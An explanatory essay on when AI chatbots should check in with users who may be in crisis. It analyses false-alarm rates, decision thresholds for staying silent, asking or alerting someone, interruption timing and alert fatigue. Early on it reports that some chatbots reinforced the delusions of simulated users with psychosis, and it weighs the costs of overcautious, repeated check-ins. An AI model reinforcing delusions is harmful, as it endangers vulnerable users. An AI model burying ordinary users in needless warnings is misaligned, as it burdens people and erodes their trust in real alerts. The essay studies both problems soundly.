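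Chatbots have made similar progress in responding to delusions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) summarises a test of five chatbots by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced the delusions of simulated users with psychosis, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely. IBTimes UK also covers research in which GPT-5.2 did well where GPT-4o had done poorly, even as conversations grew longer.

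In its 2026 evaluation of 14 kinds of behaviour, Transluce tried to make simulated users more like real ones. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce found that most models overlook the distress behind a request for help with a task. This is probably the best available evidence about misses, because the evaluation combined realistic user behaviour with the indirect signs of distress that models have struggled with in other tests. It doesn't show how often the same models would express concern to someone who was fine.

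### The same problem in suicide prediction

Psychiatrists faced the base-rate problem long before chatbots existed. Litman's estimate of how many people at high risk go on to die by suicide amounts to a positive predictive value of only 3% or 4%. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019), a systematic review, examined 64 statistical models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had good overall accuracy, but their positive predictive value for death by suicide was usually 1% or less.

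A check-in has an easier task than predicting suicide in one respect, because it only has to recognise a crisis happening now. Deaths by suicide are also much rarer than crises. Belli and colleagues cite more than 48,000 deaths in the United States in 2024, or about one for every 7,000 residents, alongside 2.2 million attempts. The very low predictive values for deaths should therefore not be applied to chatbots, although in both cases a rarer event means that a larger share of alarms will be false.

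Clinicians have better information than a chatbot and can ask patients more questions, so even a prediction that is usually wrong can be useful to them. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes research in which models using patients' health records significantly improved clinicians' assessments. Most check-ins, however, go straight to the user, with no professional to discard the mistaken ones.

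### Who receives the false alarms

Fiction is the most obvious source of error. A crime writer may need a character to plan a suicide, and the text can closely resemble a real confession. Anthropic accepts these false alarms by showing its helpline banner for such fiction. Ignoring fiction would be worse, since some people write about their own situation through a character.

Dark humour makes a crisis harder to detect because people exaggerate all the time. Someone who says they would rather die than sit through another budget meeting is almost certainly just bored. But people also joke about wanting to die when they mean it, perhaps to see how the listener reacts, and a chatbot can't hear their voice or see their face. Knowing how a particular user usually jokes would help the chatbot tell the difference more than any list of phrases.

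Questions about suicide often come from students, nurses, journalists and worried parents. A detector that reacts to the topic will flag all of them, while one that exempts anyone who claims to be doing research will miss people who use the claim as cover and real nurses who are also in crisis. The request itself is a better clue than the user's stated identity. For example, asking how common suicide is among farmers has an obvious research use, unlike asking for help putting one's own affairs in order by Friday.

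Grief may be the hardest case. A widow who writes that she just wants to be with her husband again may be expressing longing, a wish to die, or some of each. A classifier can't tell which from that sentence alone, and even an experienced clinician would have to ask her.

The widow's case also shows a weakness in the table, which sorts everyone into "in crisis" or "not in crisis" although risk is a matter of degree. Saltz and Leibowicz report that mental health professionals disagree about whether to label people by risk at all, because someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and someone labelled high-risk may already be past the worst. In the VERA-MH trial, clinicians who read the conversations gave simulated users the same risk level that the designers had assigned only 72% of the time. When they disagreed, the clinicians usually saw less risk than the designers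 had intended.

Some false alarms reach people who could use some kindness, so calling them all mistakes is too harsh. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,985 people whom the detector wrongly flagged are in distress, though not in crisis. Then 4,350 of the 11,335 flags, or 38%, reach someone who is struggling. That is much better than the 12% that reach someone in crisis, and it may explain why a company would feel comfortable with a sensitive detector.

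But if the company counts struggling users as successes when the detector flags them, it must also count them as misses when the detector doesn't. Suppose that 50,000 of the million users are struggling that week, including the 1,500 in crisis. The detector flags 4,350 of them, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to about 9%. A suicide helpline may also be wrong for many of the 3,000 flagged users who are struggling but not in crisis. They might be lonely, recently bereaved or frightened about money.

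## Choosing between silence, a question and action

A developer whose detector is right about 12% of the people it flags must still decide how the chatbot should respond to them. The chatbot could say nothing, ask the user a question, or act without asking, for example by alerting a relative. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a general method for making this kind of choice. It appeared soon after Microsoft had left most of Lumière's restraint out of the Office Assistant.

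### Lookout and the twelve principles

"Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz lists twelve principles for such software, and many are the opposite of the paperclip's faults. The software should do something people can't easily do for themselves. It should allow for uncertainty about their goals, consider their attention when deciding when to act, weigh likely benefits against harms, and ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt. People should be able to summon or dismiss it easily, and its wrong guesses should cause them little trouble. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. Horvitz also wanted software to let people correct its work, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning about its user.

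The test case was Lookout, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When someone opened an email, Lookout estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Its classifier had learned from about 500 messages that warranted using the calendar and 500 that didn't. If the probability was low, Lookout did nothing. If it was moderate, an animated character asked whether the user wanted an appointment, and if the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If the probability was high, Lookout opened the calendar and filled in the appointment for the user to check. When it couldn't work out the day, it showed the most likely week instead.

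At worst, Lookout opened an unwanted calendar window that the user had to close. A chatbot that wrongly alerts a relative can't take the alert back, so it should need much more certainty before it acts.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Horvitz gives each pair of response and true state a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The true state for Lookout was whether the user wanted to schedule something, while for a check-in it is whether the user is in crisis. The utilities below are illustrative, and "acting" means alerting another person.

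| Response | In crisis | Not in crisis | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Asking | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1p |
| Acting | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8p |

The software doesn't know which column applies, so it averages the two, weighting them by p, the probability of a crisis. For asking, this gives 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.1p. On a graph with p along the bottom, each response is a straight line that runs from its "not in crisis" utility on the left to its "in crisis" utility on the right. The best response at any probability is the one whose line is highest there, and the choice changes where two lines cross:

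- Silence and asking: 1 − p = 0.9 − 0.1p, so p = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11
- Asking and acting: 0.9 − 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, so p = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

Each crossing is an action threshold, a probability above which stepping in, or stepping in more forcefully, should do more good than holding back. If the software could not ask, it would have to switch from silence to action at p = 0.44. More than half of the alerts it sent at that probability would concern people who were fine.

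At p = 0.12, silence scores 0.880, asking 0.888 and acting 0.296, so the flag justifies asking a question but not acting. Asking beats silence by only 0.008, and that margin depends on numbers nobody has measured. Acting scores so much lower that it would be the best choice only if the utilities were very different.

Both thresholds equal c ÷ (c + b), where *c* is the harm the stronger response does to someone who is fine and *b* is the extra benefit it gives someone in crisis. For asking, *c* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.8.

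If people find the question more annoying, so that a needless one is worth 0.7 instead of 0.9, the loss from asking needlessly rises to 0.3 and the threshold for asking rises to 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or 0.27. The same 12% flag no longer justifies a question. The threshold for acting also falls, from 0.78 to 0.71, because a more annoying question is a weaker alternative to an alert. If a needless question were worth less than 0.36, asking would never be the best choice, whatever the probability.

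Horvitz notes that utilities also change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption is worse for someone who is concentrating hard, so the threshold rises. It falls for someone in a hurry, because failing to help them is worse.

Researchers who predict suicide make a similar comparison, which they call "net benefit". They count the people a model flags correctly and subtract the false alarms, weighted by how much harm a needless intervention does. With the original utilities, a needless question does one-eighth as much harm as a needed one does good. The detector's 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false alarms therefore give 1,350 − 9,985 ÷ 8, a net benefit of about 102 correct flags. With the more annoying question, the weight rises to three-eighths and the net benefit falls to about −2,394. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans,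 uses this reasoning to reject the common criticism that a model whose flags are mostly wrong must be useless.

Real interventions can have much lower thresholds than 11%. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic analysis of US primary care in which a safety plan with follow-up calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold was 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources.

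### Users who want different amounts of help

Needless offers of help bother some people more than others. *Who's Asking For Help?* (Hui and Boutilier, 2006) describes a word-completion assistant that tried to learn how much they bother each user. The assistant estimates how frustrated the user is and how much help they need at the moment, as well as two lasting traits: how easily they are distracted and how much they prefer to work independently. It infers these from behaviour. For example, rapid clicking suggests frustration, and erasing a lot of text suggests a need for help. The assistant then weighs the benefit of a suggestion the user accepts against the harm of one the user rejects, and shows its suggestions only if it estimates that doing so is better than showing none.

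In simulations with one type of highly independent user, an assistant that always offered suggestions scored an average of −10.29 per step, while the adaptive one scored −2.15. An assistant that never offered suggestions would have scored 0, so the adaptive one did some harm to these users, who wanted to be left alone. For a needy and dependent type of user, constant suggestions did best, scoring 1.64 against the adaptive assistant's 0.93.

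Four people then tried the assistant while typing on an unfamiliar keyboard layout, and three of them preferred constant suggestions. The adaptive assistant correctly judged them to be needy but still held back at times, because the researchers had set its utilities in advance and these didn't fit the users. Four people are too few to rank the policies, but a chatbot could fail in the same way, judging a user's state correctly and still choosing the wrong response because its utilities don't fit that user.

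### What an answer is worth

The table assigns a fixed utility to asking, although much of a question's value depends on what the software does with the answer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's approach to AI agents in *Proactive Service Agents* and point out that a question has no value as a source of information if no answer would change what happens next. A chatbot that will show the same helpline card whatever the user says gets no useful information by asking, though the question might still comfort the user.

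Suppose that 60% of people in crisis say so when asked, and that 5% of other people give an answer that sounds equally worrying. If a user has a 12% probability of being in crisis, a worrying answer raises that probability to (0.12 × 0.6) ÷ (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.05), or 62%, and a reassuring answer lowers it to about 5%. Under the original utilities, the chatbot should ask a further question after a worrying answer and leave the user alone after a reassuring one. A user who gives a reassuring answer may still be in danger, because 40% of people in crisis hide it in this example, and 5% is about 36 times the base rate.

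Software can also reduce uncertainty about a user's risk without interrupting them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer that checks each flag twice. Most of the researchers work for the company Sword Health. A fast classifier reads the user's message in context, and a slower reasoning model re-examines anything it flags, setting aside metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events with no sign of current risk. Only confirmed risks change the chatbot's instructions. Psychologists rated the replies in simulated conversations. With the safety layer, the estimated probability that GPT-5-chat would respond in proportion to the risk rose from 63% to 89%, without a significant increase in overreactions. A second check hardly burdens the user, so it makes sense to run one before asking the user a question.

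### If a death outweighs any annoyance

Some people will object to this calculation because no amount of annoyance seems to matter next to a death. Suppose missing a person in crisis is 1,000 times worse than asking someone needlessly, and that asking prevents all of this harm. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%. This is below the 0.15% base rate in the earlier example, so a chatbot that knew nothing about its users would have to ask every one of them about suicide every week. For each person in crisis, it would question about 666 people who were fine.

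A detector makes this less extreme, because it lowers the probability for everyone it doesn't flag. Of the 988,665 people the detector didn't flag, 150 were in crisis, or 0.015%. At 1,000 to one, the chatbot should ask only the people the detector flags. But someone who believes that a death outweighs *any* annoyance has no reason to stop at 1,000, and above about 6,600 to one, the chatbot should also ask the people the detector didn't flag.

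There is a case for asking everyone about suicide. Research suggests that the question doesn't put the idea into people's heads, and the US crisis line 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to ask it in every conversation, under its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). According to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024), they ask because the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. Suicidal thoughts must be far more common among these callers than among people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, and the callers can expect the question.

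Screening everybody can also work about as well as using a prediction model when the threshold is low enough. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* compared the two approaches among people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. They did about equally well up to a threshold of 0.06%, and the model did better above it.

The formula needs the average harm that a question prevents. The objection overstates this by counting every miss as a death and every question as a rescue. Most people in crisis survive without a check-in, and some of those who get one will die anyway. Suppose that a death is a million times worse than a needless question, and that one in every 10,000 questions to people in crisis prevents a death. The average benefit of asking someone in crisis then equals the harm of 100 needless questions, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.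 This supports asking people whose flags are right 12% of the time, but not asking everyone. Nobody knows how often a question prevents a death, and that rate affects the threshold as much as the value placed on a life does.

### How one question affects the next

The formula does not account for users remembering earlier questions. If a chatbot asked everyone about suicide every week, many people would learn to dismiss the question without reading it. Suppose that after a few months only one in ten people in crisis still responded. In the example where a miss was 1,000 times worse than a needless question, the benefit of asking would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold would rise to about 1%, too high to justify asking everyone.

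Designers of health apps have tried to account for this delayed harm. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, can send a suggestion at five times each day. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, found in data from an earlier trial with 37 adults that suggestions seemed to work less well when the app had recently sent several others. Their algorithm therefore tracks a "dosage". At each of the five daily times, it multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the last of these times. A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The app is likely to send a new suggestion only when the expected benefit exceeds the estimated future harm at the current dosage.

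A check-in system could add a similar penalty for needless questions. A penalty of 0.2 would have the same effect as the fall from 0.9 to 0.7, raising the threshold for asking from 11% to 27%. But the penalty would be hard to estimate, because a chatbot may never detect that an earlier question made someone less willing to confide in it, whereas HeartSteps can count a person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

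*Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) describes a simulation in which constant notifications made people walk more but lowered the total reward once the researchers subtracted the burden on users. This result follows largely from their assumption that the burden grows with the square of the number of notifications. The simulation shows how a policy can do well on an immediate measure but badly overall, not how quickly real users tire of being asked.

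Asking a question can be better than staying silent, even if it has negative effects later. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a health app that can survey its users, at the risk of making them less engaged later, and shows that the information can be worth that risk. But the model assumes that asking reveals the person's true state, which is much too optimistic for suicidal thoughts.

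Silence also looks better when the software can keep observing and step in later, an option that Tang and colleagues include in the value of silence. A chatbot often gets its next piece of evidence within a minute, so waiting for one more message may do little harm, but the harm can be serious if the user closes the app and doesn't return.

Tests with AI agents suggest that judging each question separately may not be enough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, proposed that an agent ask only when the expected gain exceeds the effort for the user, and found that this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. But Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, adapted the rule for simulated customer service and found that it saved users no effort. On a scale from 0 to 100, the demand on users' attention was 30.7 under this rule and 29.5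 with no restriction. A cap of one to three questions per task reduced that demand to 13.7, while the agents' average task score fell only from 49.4 to 44.7.

A strict cap on questions would be dangerous in a crisis, because the chatbot might have used them all by the time the danger became obvious. Zhang and colleagues exempt questions that the service's rules require, and a check-in system would need a similar exemption for serious warning signs.

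### Who should set the utilities

Lookout came with default utilities, but its users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold set directly still implies utilities. A company that sets its classifier's threshold to 1% has in effect decided that one needed check-in is worth making 99 needless ones.

Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes how the company made such a choice. Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly tries to search for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. To set the threshold, Meta analysed how people search and consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. It chose "a few searches" and accepted that some alerts would be needless, while acknowledging that too many would make the alerts less useful. This is more explanation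 than companies usually give, but Meta doesn't say how many mistaken alerts it considers acceptable for each correct one.

Experts can't simply tell an assistant when to stay silent, ask a question or act. The study of US veterans notes that there is no agreement on where to set the threshold for predicting suicide, and Zhang and colleagues point out that people value their own attention differently and that how much they value it isn't known in advance.

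It would make sense to divide the work, since different people know about different parts of the table. Clinicians and people who have lived through a crisis can best judge the value of silence, a question or an alert to someone in crisis. Ordinary users, including the novelists and nurses who receive many of the false alarms, can judge the burden of a needless check-in. The company should have less say, because fear of lawsuits may push it toward too many check-ins and fear of losing users toward too few. It could at least publish the ratio its thresholds imply.

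Well-chosen utilities won't help if the probabilities are wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that consistently too high or too low confidence in an AI system has the same effect as moving its threshold by that amount, and that the expected loss grows with the error. A detector that reported a 30% probability of crisis when the true probability was 12% would trigger a question even under the stricter threshold of 27%.

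### When danger is immediate

A question takes time, and someone who has already begun a suicide attempt may not have it. If the table's utility for asking a person in crisis falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for this reason, the threshold between asking and acting drops from 78% to 47%, even though a mistaken alert is as harmful as before.

988 Lifeline counsellors ask early, within roughly five minutes or the first five to seven messages, whether the person is having suicidal thoughts and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. They ask the second question to find out whether it is safe to go on talking. A person is at "imminent risk" if they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Even then, counsellors must first try to involve the person in securing their own safety and look for the least invasive step that would work. They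 may send emergency services against the person's wishes only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't take part, or when an attempt is already in progress. In those cases, the policy requires them to request emergency services with or without consent.

This rule deliberately excludes annoyance from the decision. Tang and colleagues accept that their formula doesn't cover required escalation, because silence is no longer an option. They also say that software must not take an action the user hasn't authorised, however beneficial it seems, although it may ask for permission. The two rules conflict when a person in immediate danger refuses help. 988 Lifeline puts survival first in such cases, whereas OpenAI favoured privacy in its August 2025 policy on police referrals.

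Trusted Contact avoids part of this conflict because the user has consented to it. When ChatGPT's monitoring detects a serious concern, OpenAI has the chatbot tell the user that it may notify the contact, and encourage the user to reach out first. That keeps the user involved, as 988 Lifeline's counsellors try to do. But the counsellors can consult a supervisor at any hour, and a supervisor later reviews every request for emergency services, including whether something less invasive would have worked. A chatbot that acts on its own probability estimate would need at least as much scrutiny, since it can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people before anyone notices.

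## When to interrupt and how often

A justified check-in can still come at a bad moment, or so often that people stop reading it. Researchers have studied both problems for decades, mostly by interrupting people during office tasks and by counting how often doctors dismiss warnings. None of the main interruption experiments involved people in crisis.

### Interrupting in the middle of a task

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people computer tasks that each took about half a minute, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. For two of every three tasks, a window appeared with a news summary to read or a stock-market decision to make. Half the participants saw it about halfway through the task, and the other half saw it just after finishing. Both groups did the same amount of work, so only the timing differed.

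| | Window appeared mid-task | Window appeared between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10 tasks | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Annoyance (scale of 1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The effect on speed was less clear. People in the mid-task group took 3% to 27% longer when the window interrupted them than when it didn't, depending on the task. But the two groups took about the same time overall.

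People in the mid-task group made the extra errors just as often on tasks that no window interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these participants were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If so, merely expecting an interruption can do harm, and a chatbot user who has come to expect check-ins might write more guardedly.

A pause between tasks wasn't always a good time to interrupt. Participants found the window more annoying after a hard task than after an easy one, and one wanted a break before dealing with it.

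Later experiments looked for the best moments to interrupt within a task. A breakpoint is a natural pause between two units of activity, when an interruption is less disruptive. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey used earlier measurements of people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the easiest and hardest points in three kinds of task. When someone was editing a document, the best moment to interrupt was after the last correction and before saving, and the worst was after placing the cursor but before typing the change.

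Twelve people then did similar tasks while a hidden experimenter interrupted them. They took 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moment, compared with 6.7 seconds at the worst and 5.7 at a random one. They also rated the software as more respectful when they were interrupted at the best moment. They were less annoyed, but that difference just missed statistical significance. The good moments were usually only a few seconds away from the bad ones.

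Software can detect some good moments to interrupt. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey describe a system that watches what people do on their computers and holds notifications until a fine, medium or coarse breakpoint. For a programmer, switching from editing code to testing it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project to play music is a coarse one. Interruptions are less disruptive at coarser breakpoints. Their earlier report, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), found that their software detected breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble telling the three sizes apart. Waiting for a breakpoint still reduced people's frustration.

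### Waiting, but only up to a limit

A busy person may not reach a breakpoint for a long time, so bounded deferral sets a maximum delay. The software delivers an alert when the person is free or when the time runs out, whichever comes first.

The delay can be short when software holds an alert until the user is free. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani analysed the activity of 113 Microsoft employees over three days and found that a busy spell lasted 43 seconds on average. They then used a week of email for two employees to calculate the effect of holding alerts for up to four minutes while they were busy. Alerts reaching them while busy would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to zero for the other. Neither actually worked under that limit, so the figures don't show how it would have felt.

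Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the limit should be. Let *c* be the harm of interrupting someone who is busy, *λ* the rate at which busy people become free, and *f*(*t*) the harm done by delaying the alert for a time *t*. Waiting a little longer brings a chance of avoiding *c*, and that chance grows at the rate *λ*. It also adds to the harm of delay, at the rate *f*′(*t*). In the simplest case, the software should keep waiting as long as

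*f*′(*t*) < *λc*

If busy spells last 43 seconds on average, they end at a rate *λ* of about 1.4 per minute. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm. An email that loses 0.1 units of value per minute can wait until the person is free, because 0.1 is less than 1.4. An alert should appear at once if each minute of delay does 50 units of harm. A meeting reminder falls in between. Delaying it does little harm at first but a lot once the meeting is about to start, so the limit on the delay should come just before that point.

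People may want an interruption even when it distracts them. Iqbal and Horvitz, in *Notifications and Awareness*, had 20 Microsoft employees turn off their email notifications for a week. Seventeen of the 18 who answered a survey afterwards wanted them back. When notifications were on, most people responded to only about a quarter of them by opening their email straight away. They liked knowing a message had arrived, and they could ignore it. A helpline card that a user ignores may likewise have some value if the user later remembers the helpline.

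### When a language model chooses the moment

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding assistants. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study that 15 professional developers completed. An assistant made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history. They took up 31% of the offers that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and dismissed 62%. One developer said that these offers felt like advertising. The content of the offers also varied, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

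Take-up rates held steady for five days, and Kuo and colleagues conclude that repetition did not make the offers made after commits less useful. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the same period. Users who tired of the offers could have stopped using the assistant, and the data would then no longer include their dismissals.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 18 computer science students worked with an assistant that stepped in 398 times. The students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored 35%, and were disrupted by 12%. Interventions between subtasks generally worked best. Students explained that when they stopped typing they were usually thinking hard, although the designers had assumed they had attention to spare. A chatbot could make the same mistake with someone who goes quiet while looking for words.

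Signs of difficulty are a better cue than silence alone. For *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people general-knowledge questions while sensors tracked their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. People accepted 68% of the offers of help that followed signs of difficulty, compared with 44% of those made at random times. They also answered more questions correctly when offers followed signs of difficulty (62%) than when offers were random (55%). The detector agreed with people's own reports of needing help only 61% of the time, so even a mediocre detector can improve on random timing. But its offers went to people who needed them more, so this experiment can't separate the effect of need from the effect of timing.

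The most direct test of timing in conversation is *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 89 people chat in small groups about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed and marked where they would have welcomed each one. The researchers then replayed the conversations turn by turn to 15 language models, which had to decide when to deliver the messages.

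The models often sent messages too early, with 46% arriving before any participant would have wanted them and only 1% after everyone had stopped wanting them. They hit at least one participant's ideal turn 19% of the time. People who hadn't taken part in the chats did slightly better, with 24% on an ideal turn and 40% too early. The models were better at recognising a good moment in hindsight, hitting an ideal turn 58% of the time when they could read the whole conversation first.

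Models justified speaking up solely by the message's relevance at that point in 93% of their explanations, and considered waiting in 0.14%. Yet there was usually time to wait, since a participant's acceptable window typically spanned six turns.

### What carries over to a crisis

The office experiments interrupted people with something unrelated to their work, whereas a check-in concerns what the user is already writing about. A check-in should therefore be less disorienting, although it may be more upsetting. A few lost seconds hardly matter in a crisis. The findings about annoyance and anxiety are more relevant, because a user who feels cut off may stop confiding in the AI.

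A chat has a breakpoint at every turn, when the user has sent a message and is waiting for a reply. A question in that reply can't interrupt a half-written sentence, but it can still come too soon. Almost half the messages in Wang and colleagues' test came too early, even though all of them arrived between turns. The end of a message is a fine breakpoint within a longer story, and the coarse breakpoint comes when the story ends. Someone may need ten messages to explain how their marriage ended, and a helpline card after the second could look like an attempt to close the subject.

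If the AI waits to check in, the person can finish what they are saying, but they may close the app first. Bounded deferral, which means waiting for a good moment up to a set limit, suits this situation if the limit depends on the evidence of risk. When a user states a clear intention to die, the AI should check in immediately because the harm of delay grows so quickly. After a vague remark about being tired of everything, a delay of a few turns seems reasonable. The 988 Lifeline similarly limits how long its counsellors can wait before asking about suicide, though a chatbot could reasonably wait longer when the signs are weak.

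Unlike notification software, a chatbot answers every message anyway, so it can respond with concern and ask what happened next while holding back the helpline card. The user gets some support during the delay, and their answer may show whether they need the card.

### Why people stop responding to warnings

Alert fatigue is paying less attention to warnings after seeing many of them, especially irrelevant ones. Medicine has the most data on it, because hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and records what they do next. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts.

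Across the studies, expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble or because the doctor planned to monitor the patient. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or carelessness. The same caution applies to check-ins. A novelist who closes a helpline card has made the right decision, and a company that counts dismissals will learn little unless it knows who dismissed the card and why.

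People can stop responding to warnings for at least three reasons. One is habituation, which means they notice a familiar warning less each time they see it, even if it is always accurate. Another is distrust, which develops when they learn from false alarms that a warning is usually wrong. A third is overload, which happens when they get more warnings at once than they have time to consider. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a new design may help with habituation, but it won't restore trust in a warning that is still usually wrong.

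Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

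For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more would roughly halve the acceptance rate. This suggests overload. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as roughly equivalent to false alarms because they seldom tell the clinician anything new. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

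One study of clinicians found no sign of habituation, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. But it also cites a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation seems to affect some alerts and not others. The first study's figures for overload and repetition compare clinicians with one another, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

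False alarms can also lead people to get rid of a warning. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that alert nurses when a patient's condition worsens, found that staff sometimes ignored frequent alarms or deliberately disabled them. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue, because the alerts were too ineffective for staff to rely on. A company that looked only at complaints could mistake such indifference for satisfaction.

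Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in 2007, is a famous example from computer security. Its User Account Control feature dimmed the screen and showed a permission prompt when a program tried to make a change that could affect the whole computer. Usually the user had just requested that change, by installing a program or altering a setting, so the right answer was nearly always yes. Many people learned to approve the prompts without reading them. A prompt about a malicious program looked much the same, so this habit made people more likely to approve it too. Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7 and added a slider that let users choose how often they appeared.

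Distrust is probably the greatest danger for check-ins. If only 12% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example, most people who get a check-in will learn that it was a mistake. They may remember this and distrust another check-in if they are in crisis a year later. Overload is probably a smaller danger, because few users will get several check-ins at once, the way doctors get alerts. However, a break reminder, a helpline card and a notice that the chatbot is not human could all appear in one long session.

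### How false alarms add up for one person

If errors are independent and the weekly false-alarm rate is 1%, about 41% of users who are never in crisis will get at least one needless check-in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). At a rate of 0.1%, about 5% will.

Independent errors would also spread needless check-ins fairly evenly across users, at a level most people could forgive. At the 1% rate, about 10% of users would get two or more in a year, and fewer than one in 5,000 would get five.

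In practice, a detector's errors cluster on the same users, because the things that mislead it, such as writing horror stories or working on a psychiatric ward, tend to be lasting features of a person's life. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a similar fault in hospital software. An alert about suicidal thoughts depended on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, not on the reason for the current admission. A patient with depression on that list could presumably trigger the alert again when admitted for a broken leg.

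Suppose that 2% of users have a 40% chance of a false alarm each week and everyone else has a chance of about 0.2%. The average is still 1%, and the share of users who get a needless check-in during the year falls from 41% to about 12%. But the 2% get about 21 each, which adds up to 80% of all false alarms. A company that published only its average rate would hide this difference.

Clustering also makes the problem easier to fix, because a developer can find the accounts with the most check-ins and, with the users' consent, have clinicians review a sample of them. Some of those flags will be correct, because people who live with suicidal thoughts for months or years will also see the helpline card repeatedly, and they have the most to lose if they stop noticing it.

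### Break suggestions and "not human" reminders

Some interruptions run on a timer, such as suggestions to take a break after a long session and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. New York law requires companion chatbots to give that reminder at least every three hours. A timer is simple and treats everyone alike, but it takes no account of breakpoints, so it can interrupt someone who is in the middle of describing something painful.

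Published evidence that break suggestions help chatbot users is hard to find. They might well help a person who has lost track of time, and sleep could matter a great deal to someone who is becoming manic. But a lonely person in despair could hear the same message as a request to leave. A company could test whether the suggestions help by showing them to a random half of the users who reach a given session length. It would need to ask both groups later how they had slept and felt, because shorter sessions alone would not show that anyone was better off.

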